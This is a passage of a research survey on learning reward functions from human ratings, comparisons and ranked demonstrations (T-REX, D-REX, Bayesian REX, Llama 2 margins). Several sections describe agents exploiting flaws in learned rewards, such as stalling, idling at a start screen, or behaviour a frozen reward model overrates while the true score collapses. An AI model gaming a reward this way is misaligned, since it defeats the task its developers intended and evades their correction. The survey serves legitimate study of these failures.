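Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested the two methods more directly by having the same people both rate and compare the same items. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

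Coarse ratings are a likelier cause of that gap than differences in strictness. An expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades must leave at least 18% of the pairs tied. Strictness can't explain the gap because Kendall's W uses only each expert's ranking, which stays the same if the expert marks everything one point lower. The experts also put far more work into the comparisons, since for each quality an expert rated a painting once but compared it with others about 24 times. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal.

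The researchers still needed the ratings because the comparisons gave an order with no fixed units. They tied that order to the 1–5 scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, two standard ways of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points instead of 0.16. A reward model trained on comparisons alone would have the same problem if its developer needed to know whether an answer was good enough, not just better than another.

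*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a small study of how well captions match images. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 when they rated captions directly, and from 0.8 to 1.0 when they compared two captions for the same image. When they compared captions across different images, most raters agreed completely. Comparing captions for the same image is the closest to comparing two answers to one prompt, and it improved agreement only slightly. The study left out tied ratings when converting ratings to comparisons, so ties can't explain the difference.

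Both studies measure agreement, which isn't accuracy, since judges who share a mistake agree perfectly.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose the better of two or called them equal. The table shows how often each combination of rating and comparison results occurred for 500 pairs.

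| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first | Comparison: second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Rating and comparing gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. Chance alone would produce 33% agreement, given how often each method produced each result. But in only 14.2% of pairs was one answer rated higher while the other won the comparison. In the remaining 45%, one method gave a tie and the other didn't.

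People also disagree when they answer the same question. In a separate check, a fourth annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Much of the apparent conflict between ratings and comparisons may therefore be ordinary disagreement about close pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality.

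They also suggest that people weigh different qualities when rating than when comparing, but the evidence for this is weak. According to their abstract, people rated dense answers higher and favoured accuracy when comparing. But in the example in the main text, people preferred the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when rating.

The form of feedback also affected how good the trained system looked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of feedback because human data was too expensive to collect at that scale. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained system 39.2% and the comparison-trained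 system 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained system gained 5 points over Alpaca alone and the comparison-trained system gained 4.3.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the system trained on the same form. Under comparison, the comparison-trained model had a substantial lead of 5.9 points. Under ratings, the ratings-trained model led by 0.7 points, which is far too little to show anything with 553 instructions. A safer reading is that the advantage of comparison training disappeared under ratings. The comparison-trained model also had about twice as many training judgements (46,500 to 24,600). Still, a developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons could overestimate the improvement.

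### Judges without a settled opinion

Neither form of question helps if the judge has no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions about things they had no view on, or made up a view on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

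Collecting more data won't average out errors that are biased in one direction, and developers often don't report the figures that would reveal a problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between annotators.

### Reward collected or regret

When people compare clips of behaviour, the *partial-return model* assumes that they add up the reward in each clip, while the *regret model* assumes that they judge the reward lost by not acting optimally. If actions have predictable results, then

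regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given state.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested both models with a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It loses 1 for an ordinary move on white road and 2 for one on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

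Suppose the van is ten white cells from its destination, so V is 41 (nine moves at −1, then 50). In one clip, it drives three white cells the wrong way, collects −3 and ends where V is 38, for a regret of 6. In the other, it drives three cells closer over brick, collects −6 and ends where V is 44, for a regret of 3. With logistic choices, the partial-return model gives a 95% chance that a viewer prefers the first clip, and the regret model gives the same chance for the second.

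Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers the rules, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and showed each of them 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They dropped workers who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the observed choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The regret model predicted choices clearly better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

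Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from these preferences under each assumption, regret and partial return. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. So in this small task, enough data made up for the partial-return model's worse assumption, although the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help that model. Without those pairs, its policies were worse than driving at random.

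The experimenters had taught the workers the true reward, which makes the test well controlled, but people judging a real robot have to rely on their own idea of what counts as good. The way people judge can also be changed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, moved people's choices towards either preference model by showing them the calculated regret or reward, or by training them to judge that way. Rewording the question also worked in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue.

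A developer can therefore choose a question to ask judges that suits the learning method, instead of only guessing how people judge. This matters mainly for robots and longer conversations, because the two models are largely the same for a single reply.

### Irrelevant features

Seeing two answers side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, including things that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open-weight language models acting as judges. They took pairs of answers, noted which one the judge preferred, and told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or fixing its errors. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers, and in about 9% when scoring each answer from 1 to 7.

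A second experiment makes it less likely that the lower figure comes only from a coarse scale, on which a small bias may not change a score. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one or more of three formatting instructions and made them more assertive. The two larger judges then became much worse at picking the correct answer by comparison, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions, but scoring stayed about as accurate as before. When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

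A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to reward an assertive tone. The reward gap it learns could also be large, as in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling-mistake example.

Tripathi and colleagues tested no human judges, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to people. They cite earlier work in which people favoured assertive answers, so the bias isn't unique to machines, but that doesn't show that comparing answers makes it worse in people. The annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs equal, even though nobody had matched those answers for quality, so people seem much more willing than these models to declare a tie. The answers they preferred were not longer on average than the ones they rejected, which is some evidence against a bias towards length, though it isn't evidence about tone or flattery.

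## Experiments with a known true reward: learners that beat their demonstrators

The experiments below use games for the Atari 2600 console and simulated robots, where researchers can measure the true reward, such as the game's score or how far a robot has run. They hide this reward during training and give the learner only demonstrations, comparisons or both. They then use the true reward to check whether the learner did better than its demonstrator.

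### Why imitation stops at the demonstrator's level

The simplest form of imitation, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator does in each state. A perfect copy gets the same reward as the demonstrator. A cloned policy can do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random, because always choosing the demonstrator's most common action leaves them out. Often it does worse, because one small error can lead to a state the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no example to follow.

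*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Standard methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, object that a reward learned this way encodes the demonstrator's faults.

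Suppose a robot should run as fast as possible, and the demonstrations show it running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. A reward that peaks at 3 metres per second makes the fastest demonstration optimal, and a learner trained on it will run at that speed. A reward of 0 for everything makes all three runs optimal, since no run can score higher.

Now suppose someone ranks the three runs from slowest to fastest. The ranking rules out any reward that doesn't increase as speed rises from 1 to 2 to 3 metres per second, including the all-zero reward. A reward model that continues the trend will give 6 metres per second a higher score than any demonstrated speed, and reinforcement learning can then search for a way to run that fast. But a reward that peaks at 3 metres per second also fits the ranking. Ranking poor demonstrations therefore makes improvement possible, but whether it happens depends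 on how the reward model extends the pattern to behaviour nobody demonstrated.

### A margin in favour of the demonstrated action

*Deep Q-learning from demonstrations*, which Todd Hester and colleagues published in 2018, uses a margin to keep the learner close to the demonstrator. Let q(a) be the learner's estimate of the long-run value of action a. In each demonstrated state, the loss is

max over a of [q(a) + m(a)] − q(demonstrated action),

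where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and a fixed positive number for every other action. This is a hinge loss against the strongest alternative. If the demonstrator took an action worth 2 when another was worth 3, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The loss reaches zero only when the learner rates the worse action at least 1 above the better one. A separate loss fits the estimates to the rewards and pulls the other way.

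In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave a learner an expert game tester's demonstrations in nine games, followed by up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. Most of the comparisons came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. The learner beat pure imitation in at least seven games but beat the demonstrator in only two, Pong and Enduro.

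Brown and colleagues blame the margin loss for that low number, and some of the evidence supports them. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, the learner did worse with demonstrations and comparisons than with comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues also generated extra comparisons by labelling every demonstration clip as better than a clip of the learner's early play. This helped in three games that require a lot of exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the bricks.

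However, Ibarz and colleagues found no significant improvement when they phased out the margin loss during training. Their expert was also hard to beat. Without demonstrations, the learner made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the tie to the demonstrator was useful in those games. Even with access to the true reward, Hester's method beat the best demonstration in only 14 of 41 games, according to Brown and colleagues.

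### T-REX

Brown and colleagues' own method, *Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation* (T-REX), never assumes that any demonstration is good. For most of the Atari games, it worked as follows:

1. An agent played 12 full games at different points early in its training, and the experimenters ranked the games by true score. Twelve games give 66 pairs.
2. A program drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, from pairs of differently ranked games. The clip from the higher-ranked game counted as the better one.
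3. A neural network gave a score to every observation, and training minimized the logistic loss on the gap between the two clips' summed scores.
4. A new agent trained for 50 million frames by reinforcement learning on the network's scores, with no further feedback.

Step 2 produces some wrong labels, because a good game can contain a bad passage. Brown and colleagues accepted this because the step gave them thousands of training examples from 12 games. They required the clip from the better game to start no earlier than the other clip. Without this rule, a successful late stretch of a poor game might be labelled worse than the opening seconds of a good one. The rule also biases the network toward giving higher scores as a game progresses.

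The table shows the trained agents' true scores. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment that used crowd workers' rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
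| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

Given the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth, a maze game with several objectives called Hero, it scored zero. A version of behavioural cloning that sees only the screen did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

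These demonstrators were weak, though. On average, the expert demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used were 38 times better. In the seven games that both studies used, T-REX would have beaten the expert's best score only in Breakout. The table also reports the best of three training runs for each game. Picking the best run requires the true score, which a developer who needs this method wouldn't have.

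Results on simulated robots were similar. T-REX learned from the nine worst trajectories of a robot called HalfCheetah, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, and reached 46.9. An agent trained on the true reward reached 199. With a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. In both cases the learner also received the part of the true reward that penalizes using too much force, but that penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

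T-REX also learned from games by novice human players, ranked by true score. It beat the best of these players in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze.

#### Rankings with mistakes

For the crowd rankings, six Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair of videos, and Brown and colleagues kept the majority choice. They dropped pairs with no clear majority, which left 54 to 59 labels per game. They report label accuracies of 63% to 88% in the main text, but the full results include 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

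Accuracy alone doesn't explain where T-REX succeeded. It did as well as before in Beam Rider with 63% of pairs correct, but worse than the best demonstration in Pong with 80%. In a controlled test with the one-legged robot Hopper, it tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. The experimenters created these errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most would have involved runs of similar quality, where errors do the least harm.

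T-REX can also work without anyone ranking the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues took trajectories from an agent that was learning to run and assumed that later ones were better. On most of the robot tasks, T-REX did about as well with this assumed ranking as with the true one. A learner could therefore surpass a novice after watching it practise, provided the novice was actually improving.

#### Q*bert

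The most striking result in the table, for Q*bert, is weak evidence for the method. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase. The trained agent learned to score repeatedly by luring Coily off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. But the learned reward poorly predicted the true score for games that scored higher than the demonstrations.

A later experiment suggests how this could happen. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained an agent without demonstrations, giving it a reward of 1 for every time step. It scored 17,074 in Q*bert, about 20 times the score of the best demonstration in that study. An agent can evidently collect many points in this game just by trying to stay alive.

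T-REX's reward also favours staying alive, whatever the network has learned. Before reinforcement learning, Brown and colleagues passed each score through the logistic function, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This keeps the order of individual observations, but every extra step then adds a positive reward, so longer games can move up in the order of whole games.

### When the learner is sure to win

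The second 2019 paper, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, also asks when a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. It measures performance by the *return*, the total reward with each step's delay discounted by γ. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner's expected return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations if

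J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here J* is the return of the best possible policy and J_D is the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The number e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. The number d measures how differently the learner and the best policy behave, as the largest difference between their discounted totals for any one feature.

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state can lower the return by up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2 units, because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy by 1 unit over its lifetime and overvalue the learner's policy by 1. If the true reward never exceeds 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is small.

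The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires a small d, which means the learner already behaves much like the best policy. A simpler bound, without d, holds if the learner finds the best policy for its learned reward. Under that reward, the learner's policy scores at least as high as the true best policy, and each policy's learned return differs from its true return by at most e/(1 − γ). The learner's true return is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) below J*. In the example, the learner beats any demonstrator whose average return is more than 2 below the best possible.

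The theorem guarantees only that the learner beats the demonstrations' average return. If two demonstrations have returns of 20 and 80, a learner with a return of 60 beats their average of 50 but not the better demonstration.

The theorem also depends on absolute errors in the learned reward, which comparisons don't control. In a task that never ends, a learned reward that is 0.5 too high in every state has the same best policies as the true reward. But e is then 0.5 and the last term is 100, so the guarantee can never apply to rewards between 0 and 1. The condition is sufficient for beating the demonstrator but far from necessary. It can also fail when the demonstrator is very good, because the gap on the left shrinks to zero as J_D approaches J*.

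### How much a comparison rules out

That theorem doesn't involve rankings. The argument for using them is that they narrow down the possible rewards. Brown and colleagues give an example with three actions, where the expert takes the best one. The expert's choice is consistent with a reward that treats the other two as equally bad, even if one is much worse. This matters if the environment changes and the best action stops working, because the learner then has to choose between the other two. A ranking of all three shows which of them is better.

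To measure this, they define *ambiguity* as the volume of the set of feature weights that fit the data. If trajectory i ranks above trajectory j, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φᵢ − Φⱼ) > 0,

where Φ is a trajectory's discounted total of each feature. The comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. If the cuts are random, each removes about half of the wrong weights that remain. After k comparisons, the share left is 1/2ᵏ, so seven are enough to remove 99% and ten to remove 99.9%.

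The paper acknowledges that nobody can sample random cuts in practice. Real rankings are less informative for two reasons. A ranking of 12 whole trajectories contains 66 comparisons, but the 11 between adjacent trajectories imply the other 55. Also, if the better trajectories are better in every respect, all the cuts fall in nearly the same place.

Removing 99% of the volume can still leave the reward largely undetermined. The T-REX network for Atari computes its score from 64 features in its last layer. Seven comparisons can constrain the weights on those features in at most seven directions, leaving at least 57 unconstrained. Ambiguity measures how many possible rewards remain, not how differently they would make a learner behave.

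### Rankings made by adding noise

The same paper introduces *Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation* (D-REX), which needs demonstrations but no ranking. It first clones the demonstrator's policy. It then makes worse versions of the clone by replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones, ranks the resulting trajectories with less noise higher, and runs T-REX on them.

The ranking relies on noise making behaviour worse. Suppose the clone picks the best action in a share β of states and there are many possible actions. Then the share of actions that are not the best is about

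1 − β(1 − ε).

For β = 0.6, this is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% when every action is random. The formula assumes that β is the same everywhere, but its general direction matched measurements in two robot tasks and seven Atari games, where the clone's true score fell almost steadily as noise increased.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues used 10 demonstrations per game and generated 20 trajectories at each of five noise levels. The table again shows the best of three training runs, now alongside the agent that earned a reward of 1 per time step.

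| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven Atari games and in both robot tasks. Its lowest score was also higher than the demonstrator's lowest in every Atari game except Pong.

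In the last column, agents trained on a reward for survival, which contains no information about the demonstrator, beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. This makes D-REX's achievement look smaller. The stronger evidence for D-REX comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing and so learns nothing from the survival reward. In Seaquest, however, D-REX's gain over the best demonstration was only 11%.

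D-REX also used information that wasn't in the demonstrations. Without it, the Atari agents sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward for each moment that passed. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four trajectories in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. That ranking is sensible for most games, but it is the designer's judgement.

Noise can't reveal a demonstrator's consistent faults either. If a demonstrator always keeps close to the left-hand wall for no good reason, random actions will take the robot away from it. Trajectories near the wall will then rank higher, and the reward model will learn to give them more reward. A person ranking the same demonstrations could have corrected this.

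### Judges who watch the learner improve

The backflip mentioned at the start took Christiano and colleagues 900 comparisons, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes as 900 bits of feedback. They used 800 to teach HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg. Neither behaviour has a true reward, so the evidence of success is that the videos look right.

They also ran tests on eight simulated robot tasks with a hidden true reward. An agent trained on 700 comparisons from a person nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, the learned reward gave slightly better results than the true one.

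An agent trained on a learned reward can score higher on the true reward than an agent trained on the true reward itself, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy and some rewards make the search easier. In these experiments, the learned reward tended to give credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent got useful signals earlier. In the Atari driving game Enduro, the agent rarely passes another car by accident, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. Human judges preferred clips in which the car was catching up, and the agent trained on their choices beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. A different algorithm did about as well using the true score, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward is better in general.

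Judges can mislead a learner in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues found that feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program in Beam Rider but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the learned reward then trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalized dying, which the game's score doesn't. Measured against the game's score, that penalty is an error in the reward, though many people would call it a reasonable preference.

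In a matched test on the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on the program's comparisons and others on the true total reward of each clip, with a squared loss. Comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to fit. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games, which did not have this problem because the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign.

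#### Feedback during training

The largest difference from T-REX is that these judges kept comparing clips as the learner changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and reward model together, even though the frozen models were complete from the first step. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. In the original runs, the annotator would soon have seen such behaviour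 in the clips and marked it down.

T-REX and D-REX always train the learner on a frozen reward model. This requires thousands fewer comparisons during training, but it also means that nobody has the chance to notice the learner exploiting such a mistake and correct it.

### Features that merely accompany success

A frozen reward model is most likely to go wrong when something irrelevant correlates with quality in the training data. Suppose three Breakout games end with 5, 10 and 20 bricks destroyed after one, two and four minutes. A reward for bricks, a reward for minutes and any mixture of the two all rank the games correctly. An agent trained on the minutes reward might stall for half an hour without breaking a brick, earning 30 under that reward and nothing under the true one.

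More pairs from the same three games wouldn't expose the problem, and both rewards would rank held-out games of the same kind perfectly. Reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward, which may well lead to behaviour in which the number of bricks no longer rises with the number of minutes. The objection therefore applies to any claim that a reward model is good because it predicts held-out comparisons well.

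T-REX showed a version of this in Pong, where the learned reward favoured longer games without a decisive win or loss. All the demonstrators lost, and presumably the better ones lost more slowly. The agent scored −2, compared with −6 for the best demonstration, but it didn't learn to win.

Brown and colleagues also had to remove some misleading features by hand. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them. They also covered half the dashboard in Enduro, and the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers in Seaquest. They could do this because they knew the games, but a developer teaching a robot a new task may not know which details of the picture the network is using.

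One response is to keep all the rewards that fit the ranking instead of choosing one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) do this with Bayesian REX, described in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They train a network to summarize each observation as a short list of features, freeze it, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of the ranking for any set of weights, and a sampling algorithm draws sets of weights in proportion to how well they explain the ranking. Drawing 100,000 sets takes five minutes on a laptop because each requires only a few sums and no reinforcement learning.

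The developer can then evaluate a policy under every sampled reward. In the Breakout example, some samples would put most of the weight on bricks and others on minutes, so the stalling agent would score very badly under some and very well under others. A cautious lower bound on its performance would be low, even if its average were high. The developer can't use the samples to determine which reward is right, and they offer no protection if the features leave out the bricks altogether. But they can show that the ranking doesn't support the agent's apparent success, which is a good reason to ask for another comparison.

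### Wider data for robots

Several later methods in robotics also rank by time, treating later frames of a successful demonstration video as better than earlier ones. This gives a reward for progress without human labels. Krack and colleagues object that it ties the reward to one way of doing the task and leaves the reward undefined in states the demonstrations never reached. A learner that starts from scratch will spend most of its early training in such states. Some researchers add examples of failure by playing the videos backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its progress.

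Krack and colleagues instead collected deliberately varied data. In simulation, they mixed random movement with expert behaviour, and had the expert switch to random actions after finishing the task and resume when the task came undone. The 770 trajectories cover 24 tasks. This removes many accidental correlations between appearance and success, because the data include objects that the robot almost placed correctly and then knocked away.

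The model still made some mistakes, and its accuracy fell on the pairs with the largest differences in reward. Two camera images can look nearly the same even when the gripper holds the object in one and has just lost it in the other. The approach also requires an existing handwritten reward for the simulated task. There is then no demonstrator to surpass, and the learned model is useful for supplying the same ranking from camera images when the simulator's measurements aren't available.

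## Language-model experiments: adding a margin to the training loss

Developers first added margins to the loss used to train separate reward models, and later to the loss used to train policies directly on comparisons. Many papers report only ranking accuracy. A few also report evaluations of a trained policy's answers, and the two measures sometimes give conflicting results.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

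The best-known example is in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators picked the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-label scale. Inside the logistic loss, Meta subtracted a margin based on that label from the score gap. Meta tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model and measured ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
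|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Accuracy without a margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Suppose an answer that the annotator called significantly better already scores 2 higher than the other. The gradient of the plain logistic loss with respect to the score difference then has size 0.12, and a margin of 3 raises it to 0.73. Training therefore keeps widening the score gap for longer on pairs with a clear preference. Accuracy improved most on these pairs, but on the closest pairs the large margins gave slightly lower accuracy than no margin.

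The overall gain was half a percentage point, or at most about 70 pairs, since Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of data. Meta argues that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for the chatbot, which would make the 1.6-point gain on those pairs more relevant.

The comparison covers only reward models, so we don't know whether the chatbot itself improved. The margin pushed scores towards two extremes, more so with the large margins, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. Two features of Meta's training probably softened the effect. Until the fourth version of the chatbot, Meta trained it only on the top-scored of several sampled answers, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. When Meta later added reinforcement learning, it first rescaled the scores to a standard average and spread. Rescaling cancels a general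 widening of the gaps between scores, but not a change in their relative sizes.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that annotators had labelled a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" as the Llama 2 chatbot improved, and the margin for those pairs was 0. Another is that a large enough dataset already teaches the reward model most of what the strength labels could add. Lambert writes that no standard way of using such labels has emerged.

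### Margins without strength labels

Asking annotators how much better an answer is takes extra effort, so several groups have calculated margins from model scores instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) averages the score gap between the two answers over several reward models to estimate the strength of each preference, and uses it as the margin. Adding this margin only to the strongest preferences brought little improvement, because their gaps were already large, but adding it to all the data helped. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin to the reward model's confidence and reports gains in accuracy and on downstream tasks.

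Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, instead give larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart. This often reverses Meta's rule, under which close pairs got the smallest margins. In each training batch, they calculate a cost for every combination of a preferred and a rejected answer:

cost = γ · similarity + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(score gap)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and γ = 0.5 worked best. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 and a score gap of 0.2 have a cost of 0.68. Two answers with a similarity of 0.4 and a score gap of 3 have a cost of 0.22.

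The next step uses *optimal transport*, a method for finding the lowest-cost way to move goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the preferred answers are the sources and the rejected answers are the destinations. The margin for a comparison is the cost of moving its preferred answer's share, so it depends on the other pairs in the batch as well as the comparison itself.

The formulas leave the size of these margins unclear. The paper first gives each answer in a batch of N pairs a weight of 1/N. Since no cost can exceed 1, no margin could then exceed 1/N, which is 0.016 for a batch of 64 and would hardly change the loss. A simpler variant in the same paper adds up the costs without the transport step and could produce margins as large as 64.

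Li and colleagues report higher ranking accuracy with the transport margins in most of their tests. In one, they trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons after corrupting 20% of the labels. Average accuracy on three test sets was 72.4% with the plain logistic loss, 74.0% with a fixed margin of 1 and 76.2% with the transport margins. With 40,000 clean comparisons, the transport margins beat the plain loss by 5 to 11 points on the same test sets, but they took the figures for the older methods from another paper.

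The gains were smaller for a stronger model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the new loss scored 92.1 on RewardBench, against 91.8 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 92.5 for a Skywork model. Further training of the Skywork model with the new loss raised its average to 93.4. (The paper prints 94.4, but its four category scores average 93.4.)

They also ran a best-of-N test with 300 prompts, in which a larger reward model rated the answers that each smaller one had selected. For several of the older losses, answer quality levelled off or fell once N passed about 20, but with the transport margins it kept rising up to N = 405.

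Finally, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning. Its average on nine benchmarks was 55.7 before this training, 56.9 after training on the Skywork model's scores and 58.6 after training on the new reward model's scores. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the margin, because the reinforcement-learning test didn't include a reward model trained in the same way without a margin. The benchmarks also measure knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they give little evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

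### Learning the thresholds

A designer who sets margins by hand has to decide how far apart "slightly better" and "significantly better" should be. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these numbers aren't derived from a model of the judge and need retuning whenever the labels change. They instead learn the thresholds between labels during training, along with the scores. In their model, a judge perceives the true score gap plus a logistic error and reports the label for the interval the result falls in.

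Suppose "slightly better" starts at a perceived gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3, with the same thresholds in the other direction. If the true gap is 2, the judge says "significantly better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "about equal" 11%, and prefers the other answer a little under 8% of the time. Training finds the scores and thresholds that make the observed labels most probable.

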